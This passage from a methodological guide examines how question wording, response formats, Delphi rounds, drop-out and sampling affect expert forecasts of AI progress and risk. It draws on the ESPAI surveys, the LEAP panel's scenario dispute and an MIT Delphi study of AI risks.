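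ESPAI cannot separate these explanations because the two versions differ in several ways. An organiser could separate them by varying each difference separately. For example, the organiser could give the instruction about disruption to a random half of the FAOL group, then give the four occupations to a random half of each resulting group.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half saw fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the probability of HLMI within each. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, although in principle both forms elicit the same belief.

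A survey using only fixed probabilities would have put the date at about 2040, and one using only fixed years at about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, and the headline date of 2047 depends on that choice.

It is unclear why asking about fixed years produces later dates. The numbers in the question may influence respondents. Someone asked to name the year for a 10% chance may start near the present and then consider later years. Someone asked about a period of 10 years may feel that such an extreme event deserves only a small probability, and then raise it cautiously for longer periods.

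With a large panel, it is best to give each question form to a random half of the panel and publish both results. A panel of 25 is too small to split, so its organiser should choose one form, keep it in every round and report which one it used. Many studies of AI timelines use only fixed probabilities, and their dates may be earlier than the same people would have given in the other form.

Some respondents also entered their answers incorrectly. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave an event a lower probability over a longer period, which is impossible because anything that happens within 10 years has also happened within 20. Seven of them gave answers that added up to 100%, presumably because they were dividing the probability between periods. Others typed a calendar year such as 2033 instead of a number of years. An online form can catch all of these errors while the respondent can still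 correct them.

### Wording and small probabilities

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the answers about human extinction broke a basic rule of probability, that an outcome can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen. The survey gave three versions of the question to different respondents. One was about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another was about the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%.

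Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. The difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors and was in the same direction in 2022, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

The format in which people give a probability may matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the organisers of XPT, in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some of them first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others'.

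AI Impacts doubts that this undermines ESPAI's 5%. It argues that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who haven't. It adds that the effect had appeared in only one study. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that 5% is accurate. The lightning example may have made some people's estimates too low, just as a percentage box may make others' too high. An organiser who needs forecasts of very unlikely events should test both formats and be wary of any conclusion that depends on which one is used.

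Some changes in wording make little difference. When AI Impacts added work on bias in AI models to its examples of AI safety research, respondents' views on how much society should prioritise such research hardly changed (p = 0.56).

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Random assignment can show that wording matters, but not that panellists and organisers understand a question differently. LEAP ran into this problem in November 2025.

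In the first LEAP survey, in the summer of 2025, panellists read three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the "moderate" one it is an effective collaborator, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most areas. The panellists then forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The organisers could then score the forecasts against the panel's votes. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

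*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published on 10 November, presented these shares as probabilities. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated the figure as the chance experts gave the technology leaders' timeline.

Within days, critics on an online forum objected that the words "best matching" were missing, since a world can resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without reaching it. A member of the LEAP team quickly agreed to restore the qualification. The critics then objected, more seriously, that panellists had forecast a share of votes rather than a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

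The team member at first defended the probabilities, arguing that a large panel's later judgement is a fair stand-in for the truth. By 2 December, the institute had revised its text to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. It maintained that its main findings did not depend on this question, one of 18, and that seems right. But the revision could not settle what the panellists had meant. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question were about the probability of each scenario.

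A worked example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Let p be a panellist's own probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it if it didn't. The panellist should then expect a share of

p × a + (1 − p) × b

The four imaginary panellists below have very different beliefs about AI, but all of them should answer 23%.

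| Panellist | Own chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share | Chance that "rapid" is the most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| B | 10% | 85% | 16% | 23% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| D | 0% | – | 23% | 23% | 0% |

Only A's answer equals their own probability of rapid progress, because A expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. B thinks some colleagues will see rapid progress whatever happens, while C thinks many will refuse to admit it even if it happens. Nobody can calculate p from 23% without knowing a and b.

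Panellists also had to reduce a range of possible shares to one number. B thinks there is a 90% chance that the share will be 16% and a 10% chance that it will be 85%. The weighted average is 23%, but B could reasonably have entered the most likely share, 16%, instead. Squared-error scoring rewards the average, but few people will work that out during a survey.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same scenarios but asked for the probability that each would be an expert panel's most common choice. They reminded respondents to allow for uncertainty about AI in 2030 and for disagreement among experts about any given level of AI. The last column of the table shows the four panellists' answers to this wording, which do distinguish them from one another.

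Economists in their study gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. The drop from 23% may not be due to the new wording, because the two studies also had different respondents and dates. LEAP's experts answered an abridged version of the new survey in February 2026, and their median for the rapid scenario was 20%, compared with 10% for the experts in Karger and colleagues' sample. The LEAP figure is close to the original 23%, which suggests that many panellists had already read the first question as one about probability. This is weak evidence, though, because AI had advanced in the meantime.

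LEAP has since asked for probabilities in other questions that depend on a vote. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement and, if it happened, a median year of 2050.

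Even this clearer question is easy to misquote. The 2050 date is conditional on the panel agreeing at some point this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it won't, the probability by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A footnote in the institute's own post also describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile. Printing the exact question beside each result would prevent both misunderstandings.

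Votes of this kind have other weaknesses. The people who vote in 2030 may not be those who joined in 2025, and panellists who forecast rapid progress will have a reason to vote that it happened. A measurement is better where one will exist. Where none will, organisers can ask for each panellist's own probability as well as a forecast of the vote, as one of LEAP's critics proposed. Nobody can score that probability objectively, but it is what most readers want to know.

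Another complaint was about the "slow" scenario, which described very advanced AI. In it, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. One critic thought this was close to AGI and objected that panellists who expected less progress had no scenario to choose. Calling it "slow" could also lead people to treat it as the least progress that might happen.

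The LEAP team replied that "best matching" covered any slower outcome, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. That reply deals with the missing option but not with how the institute presented the result. Its paper described the 28% for "slow" as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels", but a panellist could have favoured that scenario while expecting considerable progress. Panellists were also forecasting different things if some thought the scenario was nearly AGI and others thought it described 2025.

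### Drafting a question

The organiser should first define the event so that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. LEAP's scenarios did this well for capabilities, which counted only if a system could do the work about as reliably as a human professional and for no more than that person's salary over the same time. Without such limits, one panellist may picture a costly demonstration that works once, while another pictures a dependable product. Plain language matters especially on a panel that mixes researchers with policy staff and self-taught engineers. LEAP's organisers also let panellists suggest content. They collected free-text answers about AI's limitations in one survey and turned the most common ones into a forecasting question in the next.

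The question should also name who will settle it and what happens if they can't. Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, will judge LEAP's question about it. If Epoch publishes no credible result, the institute will decide with advice from at least three experts from outside the panel. The rules also cover changes to the problems and the possibility that a model has trained on them. Such rules guard against arguments years later about whether a forecast came true, when everyone involved knows which answer would make them look right.

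Questions about large events usually need to be split into parts. A question about HLMI could become separate questions about office work and physical work, or about what machines can do and what employers will adopt. LEAP's scenarios combined research, creative work, software and robotics, which may advance at very different speeds. Separate questions reveal disagreements that a single number would hide, but they also give panellists more chances to contradict themselves. Karger and colleagues checked whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether their other forecasts were consistent, and invited people to correct any problems. The corrections changed the group results only slightly.

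For quantities, panellists should give a low, a middle and a high value, and the organiser should say exactly what each one means. In LEAP, the low value is the one that the panellist thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's low value was 9% and middle value 18%. Uncertainty within individual forecasts accounted for 49% of the variation in LEAP's answers, and collecting only the middle values would have missed it.

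The order of the three values matters too. In the IDEA protocol, which the Great Barrier Reef study used, panellists give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess. This guards against overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to set the range too close to it. Whichever order the organiser chooses, all panellists should follow it.

Base rates give panellists a common starting point and discourage guesses that ignore the past. They also influence answers, so errors in them are serious. LEAP's panellists read that AI assisted 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the source implied about 4.1%. Their median forecast of 18% was nine times the figure they had seen but only about four times the corrected one. Another LEAP question gave a wrong total for blue-collar jobs that implied 11% growth in a year, directly above a correct statement that growth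 was 2.67%. A second person should check every figure, and a large study can withhold the base rate from a random group to measure how much it changes the answers.

The last step is a think-aloud pilot, in which test respondents take the survey while explaining what they think each question means and how they are reaching an answer. AI Impacts does this, and refined its new questions for 2023 over several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. This guards against misreadings that would not be visible in the finished data. The Forecasting Research Institute had to drop a question about AI tutoring in schools from its analysis because so many panellists had misinterpreted it.

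Even a small pilot can catch common problems. If one reader in five misunderstands a question, ten test readers have an 89% chance of including at least one who does. If only one in twenty misunderstands it, the chance is 40%, so a pilot of this size will often miss rarer misreadings. Organisers can improve their chances of catching a misreading by giving test readers an invented belief to enter. For LEAP's scenarios, they could have told readers to suppose that rapid progress had a 10% chance and that the panel would be divided about it. Anyone who entered 10% would have been answering a different question from the one asked.

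## Running a Delphi study

Once panellists understand the questions, the organiser has to decide whether they should see one another's answers. A colleague's answer can alert a panellist to a fact they have overlooked, but it can also tempt them to follow the crowd. RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to let panellists learn from one another without this pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), explain that it was meant to draw better forecasts from experts than a traditional meeting would. In a meeting, a forceful or senior member can sway everyone else, and people dislike backing down from positions they have taken in public. Delphi panellists answer anonymously, which should reduce both problems.

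### The steps and the choices at each one

Each panellist first answers alone, giving a number and a written rationale. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers with the names removed, and panellists revise their answers in rounds until the organiser's stopping rule is met. The panel's forecast is the mean or median of the final answers.

In a classical Delphi study, the first round has no fixed questions. Panellists say which issues matter, and the organiser turns their replies into a questionnaire. Most later studies skip this step to save time. An open first round is worth having on a subject like AI's effects on society, where the organiser may not know which developments to ask about.

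The most important choice is probably what panellists see between rounds. Many studies show them only the group's mean or median, so they can see that they differ from the group but not why. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists only averages and others only reasons, and asked a third group to answer again without feedback. The panellists who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their answers, but their changes tended to make the answers more accurate, and they improved the most. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to the truth.

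Averages leave out the reasons behind forecasts. Dan Mayland's 2% forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems rested on the two-year wait in the prize rules. If he had given it on a Delphi panel whose median was, say, 10%, he would have looked like a lone pessimist in a summary of the numbers. If the summary had included his reason, anyone could have checked the rules and lowered their own forecast.

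In the classical version, the facilitator asks for reasons only from panellists whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, because people can reach similar numbers for different reasons. Two panellists who both say 2040 for human-level AI would react to the same news in opposite ways if one expects current methods to get there slowly and the other expects them to fail and something new to replace them.

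Reading everyone's reasons is practical only on a small panel. Rowe and Wright suggest five to 20 people from varied specialities, and two experiments they review found no clear difference in accuracy among panels of three to 11. They also suggest three rounds, though the evidence for this is limited. In one experiment accuracy rose until the fourth round, and in another it rose until the third and then fell.

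Organisers disagree about when to stop. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, advises continuing until the panel's answers are close enough to count as consensus. Rowe and Wright would stop when answers are stable, even if they are still far apart, and they warn against adding rounds to force agreement. Stability is the better rule for AI forecasts, because an organiser who keeps going until people agree will eventually get agreement whatever the evidence, if only because panellists tire. The organiser should also set the rule before the first round, for example by deciding to stop once fewer than one panellist in ten changes an answer.

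Rowe and Wright recommend weighting every panellist equally in the final summary. If a few extreme answers would distort the plain mean, they recommend using the median or a mean that leaves out extreme values. The summary should also give the spread of answers and the main reasons on each side. Publishing the first-round results next to the final ones lets readers see how much of the final agreement existed before panellists saw each other's answers.

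### Why revision can improve a forecast, and when it can't

The leading explanation for Delphi's successes is that panellists who know less about the subject move their answers further towards the group's, which shifts the average towards the answers of those who know more. Rowe and Wright found this pattern in their 1996 experiment, where the panellists who were most accurate in the first round changed their answers least afterwards.

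A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let xᵢ be a panellist's first answer, m the mean of all the first answers, and wᵢ the fraction of the distance to m that the panellist moves after seeing it. The panellist's second answer is

xᵢ + wᵢ × (m − xᵢ)

and the panel's new mean is

m + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(m − xᵢ)

The distances m − xᵢ add up to zero because m is the mean. So if everybody moves the same fraction of the way to the mean, the answers get closer together but the panel's forecast doesn't change. The mean changes only if people on one side of it move more in total than people on the other, and it then moves towards the people who moved less. This makes the forecast more accurate only if the true value is also on their side of the original mean.

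Suppose five people forecast how many months it will take an AI system to reach a certain score on a test. The table shows their first answers and two ways they might respond to seeing the mean.

| Panellist | Round one | Round two, if A and B hold firm and the rest move halfway | Round two, if everyone moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| C | 28 | 27 | 27 |
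| D | 36 | 31 | 31 |
| E | 42 | 34 | 34 |
| Mean | 26 | 23.2 | 26 |
| Highest minus lowest | 32 | 24 | 16 |

Suppose A and B keep their answers because they build such tests, and the system reaches the score after 12 months. The second round has then reduced the panel's error from 14 months to 11.2. If nobody knows more than anyone else and everyone moves halfway, the error stays at 14 months, even though the range of answers halves, which can be mistaken for progress.

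Confidence without knowledge can make the panel's forecast less accurate. Suppose that A and B are very sure of themselves but have no special knowledge, and that the system takes 40 months. Their firmness then increases the panel's error from 14 months to 16.8. The organiser would see the same numbers as if A and B were experts, and could tell the two cases apart only by the quality of their rationales or by the eventual outcome.

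The evidence is mixed on whether confident panellists are less likely to change their answers. One experiment that Rowe and Wright review found that they are, but their own found no such link. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright draw on social psychology research to argue that pressure towards consensus survives in Delphi studies, and that a panellist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. An assured tone can still come through when panellists are anonymous. Sackman was harsher in his 1975 *Delphi Critique*, describing what such studies produce as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus".

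An older experiment by Jolson and Rossow fits the explanation well. They asked a panel of computing staff and a panel of naval personnel to estimate the answers to factual questions. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions from its own field and less accurate on questions outside it.

On some AI questions, such as what a benchmark measures, how a prize committee works or how long a data centre takes to build, some panellists know more than others, and rounds in which they give reasons can spread that knowledge. But nobody has shown that they know more than the rest about the date of human-level AI. The panellists who keep their estimates may be those who have defended a date in public, and the others may move towards a figure they have all read. If a panel's dates converge and the rationales contain no new fact or argument to account for it, the most likely explanation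 is conformity.

### What controlled comparisons found

Rowe and Wright tallied the experiments that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi did better than a plain average of people who had not interacted in 12 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. In many of these, the plain average was the same panel's first-round result. Delphi did better than traditional meetings in five comparisons and worse in one. The review's summary reports one tie with meetings, while the main text reports two, plus a study in which the better method depended on the task.

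The count of 12 studies to two overstates the case for Delphi. Only five of the 12 showed a significant improvement. One of those five was by Rowe and Wright themselves, and two others may have used the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was too small to be significant, appeared more often than not, or held only under certain conditions.

Some of the improvement may also come from answering twice. In two experiments, panels that reconsidered their answers without feedback did as well as or better than panels that received it. In *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* (2020), Delphi panellists in health research said that having time to reflect was an important reason for revising their scores, as was thinking from other people's point of view after seeing how those people had scored. An organiser who can't run a full Delphi study might get part of the benefit by asking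 everyone the same questions again a month later.

The experiments may also understate how well the method works. Most asked students for almanac facts, such as the diameter of Jupiter, and fed back average answers without the reasons behind them. Students guessing at such facts have little to teach one another. A panel of specialists who can exchange reasons could gain more.

Very little of this evidence is about forecasts, and the results are mixed. Parenté and colleagues found that Delphi rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. That is mildly encouraging for AI timelines, but the researchers could only score events that happened soon enough to check. In Brockhoff's experiment, Delphi panels were more accurate than face-to-face groups on almanac facts but less accurate on forecasts, possibly because the forecasts were harder. Rowe and Wright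 favour Delphi overall, but admit that the gain in accuracy is sometimes too small to justify the time and expense.

### The MIT study of AI risks

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT was much larger than these experiments. Its 272 panellists judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. The first round, in September 2025, collected ratings and optional comments. In October and again in November, panellists saw charts of the group's answers along with the anonymised comments, and could revise their own answers. Of the panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

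Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The scale covered ten types of harm, three of which appear below.

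| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
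| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was still above 10% for five of them and at least 5% for all 24. The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

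| Risk | Panellists claiming knowledge | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
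| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of these five means very little, because the severity scores are almost identical and the intervals overlap. The panel also judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to these risks, and general-purpose AI developers and public authorities most responsible for dealing with them. It rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors.

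Both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, count as a "catastrophe". Readers may think of the deaths, and some panellists may have had money in mind and others deaths. The levels also don't match well across types of harm, since interference in an election counts as no worse than losing $10,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. After a pilot, they had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year, but this left a loss of $50 billion without a level.

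An average can also hide disagreement. A mean of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20%, or from one in which a quarter say 65% and the rest say 5%. The study's best-known result is an average, and the researchers report that panellists diverged sharply over how much probability to give to catastrophe. They didn't test these estimates for consensus because they thought the usual tests don't suit probabilities spread over several levels.

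Saeri and colleagues did test for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, which panellists rated from 1 to 5. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it, although a supplement to the paper gives the latter figure as 50%. When panellists rated how vulnerable each group was, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes. The rule may explain part of this. A median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5, which is already close to the share of exact answers required, while a median of 3 doesn't guarantee that share. However, the 90% requirement is easier to meet with a median of 3, because answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count, whereas only 4 and 5 count when the median is 5.

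The main text reports only the final ratings, so readers can't tell from it how far the answers moved between rounds. A supplement describes feedback on vulnerability in the second and third rounds, but feedback on severity only in the third, so panellists may have had just one chance to revise the headline probabilities. The questionnaire filled in each person's earlier answers automatically. This saved a lot of work, since panellists claimed knowledge of about eight risks on average and each risk needed 28 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. But it made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option, so stable answers may partly reflect fatigue.

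Because there were so many comments, panellists saw a summary written by AI above the originals. One summary, on AI that pursues its own goals, began with the "concerned experts" and described the sceptics near the end. That order may not have influenced anyone, but whoever writes the summaries in a large Delphi study has an influence that no single panellist has. The organiser should have somebody from each side check each summary before panellists see it.

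The comments may well have kept the researchers from mistaking low ratings for harm to AI systems themselves for a lack of concern. They showed that many panellists had struggled to apply a scale designed for harm to people. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and warned against reading them as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

Saeri and colleagues had accepted that risk specialists might be less well calibrated than tested forecasters. They note that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people rating only their own subject may be especially worried about it. They describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is worded less carefully. Its headline is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at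 least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

The researchers' one outside check is that their figures agree with those from forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, under which 2% and 20% would agree. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk are seriously worried about many different risks, but much weaker evidence that any one of the probabilities is right.

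### Using Delphi to map disagreement

For questions with no correct answer for a panel to converge on, Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970, in which the organiser tries to bring out the full range of positions and the assumptions behind them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used it in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) to study how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry experts in spring 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds.

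The panellists rated separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. For example, 86% thought it desirable for the world to have robust institutions for governing AI by 2030, but only 28% thought it likely. Asking for both ratings makes it harder for panellists to pass off a hope as a forecast, and organisers of ordinary forecasting studies could easily do the same. The panel agreed strongly on some policies. Four-fifths opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, though only one of the 19 people in that round worked in industry.

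The written answers also showed that panellists who gave similar ratings for the overall risk from AI had different risks in mind. Some were thinking of harms to society in the next few years and others of threats to human survival. A conventional Delphi study that fed back only the average would have reported agreement. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know about such differences more than they need consensus, because it matters whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. More data might settle a dispute about facts, but further rounds will not resolve disagreement over who ought to be responsible for AI.

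Ojanen and colleagues still measured consensus, but they used a lenient rule, counting it as "high" if more than 80% of panellists chose either of two neighbouring points on a five-point scale. On whether governments would severely restrict large AI models within a few years, about nine of the 22 panellists were neutral and nine thought it unlikely. This counts as high consensus, though half of those 18 people expressed no view either way. Unlike in a usual Delphi study, the researchers also didn't show panellists the full first-round results. Their study is therefore more useful as a pair of linked surveys than as a test of whether Delphi changes minds.

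In an earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used Delphi to decide what forecasters of AI should work on. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part. They began with open questions, as in the classical version, and turned the replies into lists of research questions and methods. Twelve panellists then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. They considered how to validate forecasts of AI progress the most important question, with a mean of 4.62. Among methods, they preferred combinations of statistics and judgement (4.52) to Delphi studies (3.69) and forecasting tournaments (2.99). Only six to eight people rated each of these items, so the gap between Delphi and tournaments could easily be due to chance. The open first round was probably more useful than the scores, because it produced a list of questions that no single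 organiser would have written.

### Panellists who leave

All three studies lost people between rounds. At MIT, 58 of the 272 panellists did not finish, and three of Gruetzemacher's 15 dropped out before the ratings. In the European study, ten of the 22 people who answered the first round did not return for the second, and seven newcomers joined. Rowe and Wright note that accuracy should improve if the worst forecasters leave, but that nobody knows whether those who leave are the worst forecasters or just the busiest or least patient.

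Drop-out can create a consensus without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2035. Seven give answers between 15% and 25%, averaging 20%, and three say 80%. The organiser sends round a summary showing those three that they are far from the group, and asks them to defend their answers in the next questionnaire, so they stop replying. The panel's mean falls from 38% to 20%, and the remaining estimates are all within ten points of each other. An organiser who compared only the summary figures from the two rounds would report that discussion had brought the experts together. Asking only outliers for their reasons makes this more likely, because it gives extra work to the people with the most reason to leave.

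Nobody has shown that this happened in the MIT study, and too few people dropped out for that alone to have produced the main results. If the 79% who finished put the chance of catastrophe from a risk at 20% on average, and those who left would have said 5%, the whole panel's average would still have been about 17%. But the main text omits the simplest available check, which is to compare the early answers of the people who left with those of the people who stayed.

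Organisers can make that comparison after every round. They should measure changes of opinion only among people who answered both times, and recalculate the final result with each leaver's last answer included. If the agreement disappears when the leavers are included, it came from their departure. Organisers should check the effect of newcomers in the same way. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between 12 returning and seven new panellists, but with so few people they could have detected only a very large one.

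## Running a large survey or a standing panel

A repeated survey draws a new sample each time, so it can question far more people than a Delphi study, which tries to keep the same panellists but loses some along the way. ESPAI is the longest-running survey of this kind on AI. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

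The 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd also reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The forecast was therefore probably out of date by the time most people could read it.

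The dates forecast in a repeated survey can move earlier from one round to the next because researchers have changed their minds or because the organisers have reached different researchers. A standing panel avoids this ambiguity as long as its members stay.

A panel also needs fewer people to detect a change. Suppose that people's ratings of AI's importance have a standard deviation of σ, and that one person's ratings on two occasions correlate at r. With n people each time, the standard error of the change in the average is

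σ × √(2/n)

for two fresh samples, and

σ × √(2(1 − r)/n)

for a panel. If σ is 1 point, r is 0.7 and n is 200, the standard error is 0.10 points for the fresh samples and 0.055 for the panel. A repeated survey would need about 670 people each time to do as well. In return, it gives a more current picture of the field. A panel recruited in 2025 contains nobody who took up AI research in 2026 unless the organisers add newcomers.

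### The ESPAI series

For the first two rounds of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people, offered them $50 each and sent several reminders.

| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
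|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which lets it ask about many more topics in a survey that takes each person a quarter of an hour. It explains that an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, though some critics took the small numbers beside each result to mean that most people had refused to answer. The main drawback is lower precision, since 5% of the 2023 sample is only about 140 people. The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is better supported, because Grace and colleagues had 1,714 answers. Turning those answers into one date took modelling choices, which Adamczewski (2024) re-examines in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

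Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, points out that the expected wait for HLMI shortened by about eight years between 2016 and 2022, based on a preliminary date of 2059. The forecast date barely changed over that period, but it would have moved to 2067 if researchers had still thought HLMI was 45 years away.

The 13-year move between 2022 and 2023 is harder to interpret, because AI Impacts tripled the number of venues at the same time. If nobody at the two original conferences had changed their mind, the four new venues would have to account for the whole move to 2047. Authors from those venues would then have had to average 2034 if the original conferences supplied half the 2023 answers, or about 2043 if they supplied only a quarter. These figures treat the headline date as a simple average.

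For the added venues to explain the whole shift, researchers in neighbouring parts of the same field would have had to differ by 17 to 26 years, which seems too much. Müller and Bostrom's four groups came from much more varied communities, and their medians were only ten years apart. AI Impacts also got similar answers about existential risk after it added the venues, which is weak evidence that the new respondents were not very different from the old ones. The two surveys were fourteen months apart and asked mostly identical questions, and ChatGPT appeared between them. Most of the shift was probably a real change of opinion, though some of it may have come from the sample. Organisers who widen a survey can largely settle how much the sample contributed by also publishing the new result for the old venues alone.

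The number of respondents fell from 2,778 to 1,580 in the 2024 round, and AI Impacts mentions tens of thousands of people who didn't take part, which suggests a response rate below 10%. If the people who stopped answering were mostly those with little interest in the subject, the forecast dates could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

Changing how a survey recruits people can affect its results far more than adding a few conferences. Epoch AI describes a survey on AI progress in 2025 that drew 421 people, mainly through posts on X and a newsletter from AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Some professional or academic experience in AI was claimed by 73% of respondents, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the respondents' median date for HLMI as 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2023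 ESPAI date. Part of the gap may come from the definition of HLMI used in the survey. Epoch AI quotes it as covering every task, while the AI Futures Project describes it as covering only cognitive tasks.

This sample was unrepresentative, so 2030 shouldn't be quoted as the view of AI researchers. But an unrepresentative sample can still forecast well, and this one was about right on 2025 benchmark scores. Representativeness matters most when the aim is to report what a profession believes.

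### Who answers and who doesn't

Even a complete list of authors gives a biased result if the people who reply differ from those who don't, a problem survey researchers call non-response bias. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Other critics suspect that people worried about AI were over-represented, which inflated the survey's answers about human extinction. Those answers made headlines in January 2024, and Scientific American published a response titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

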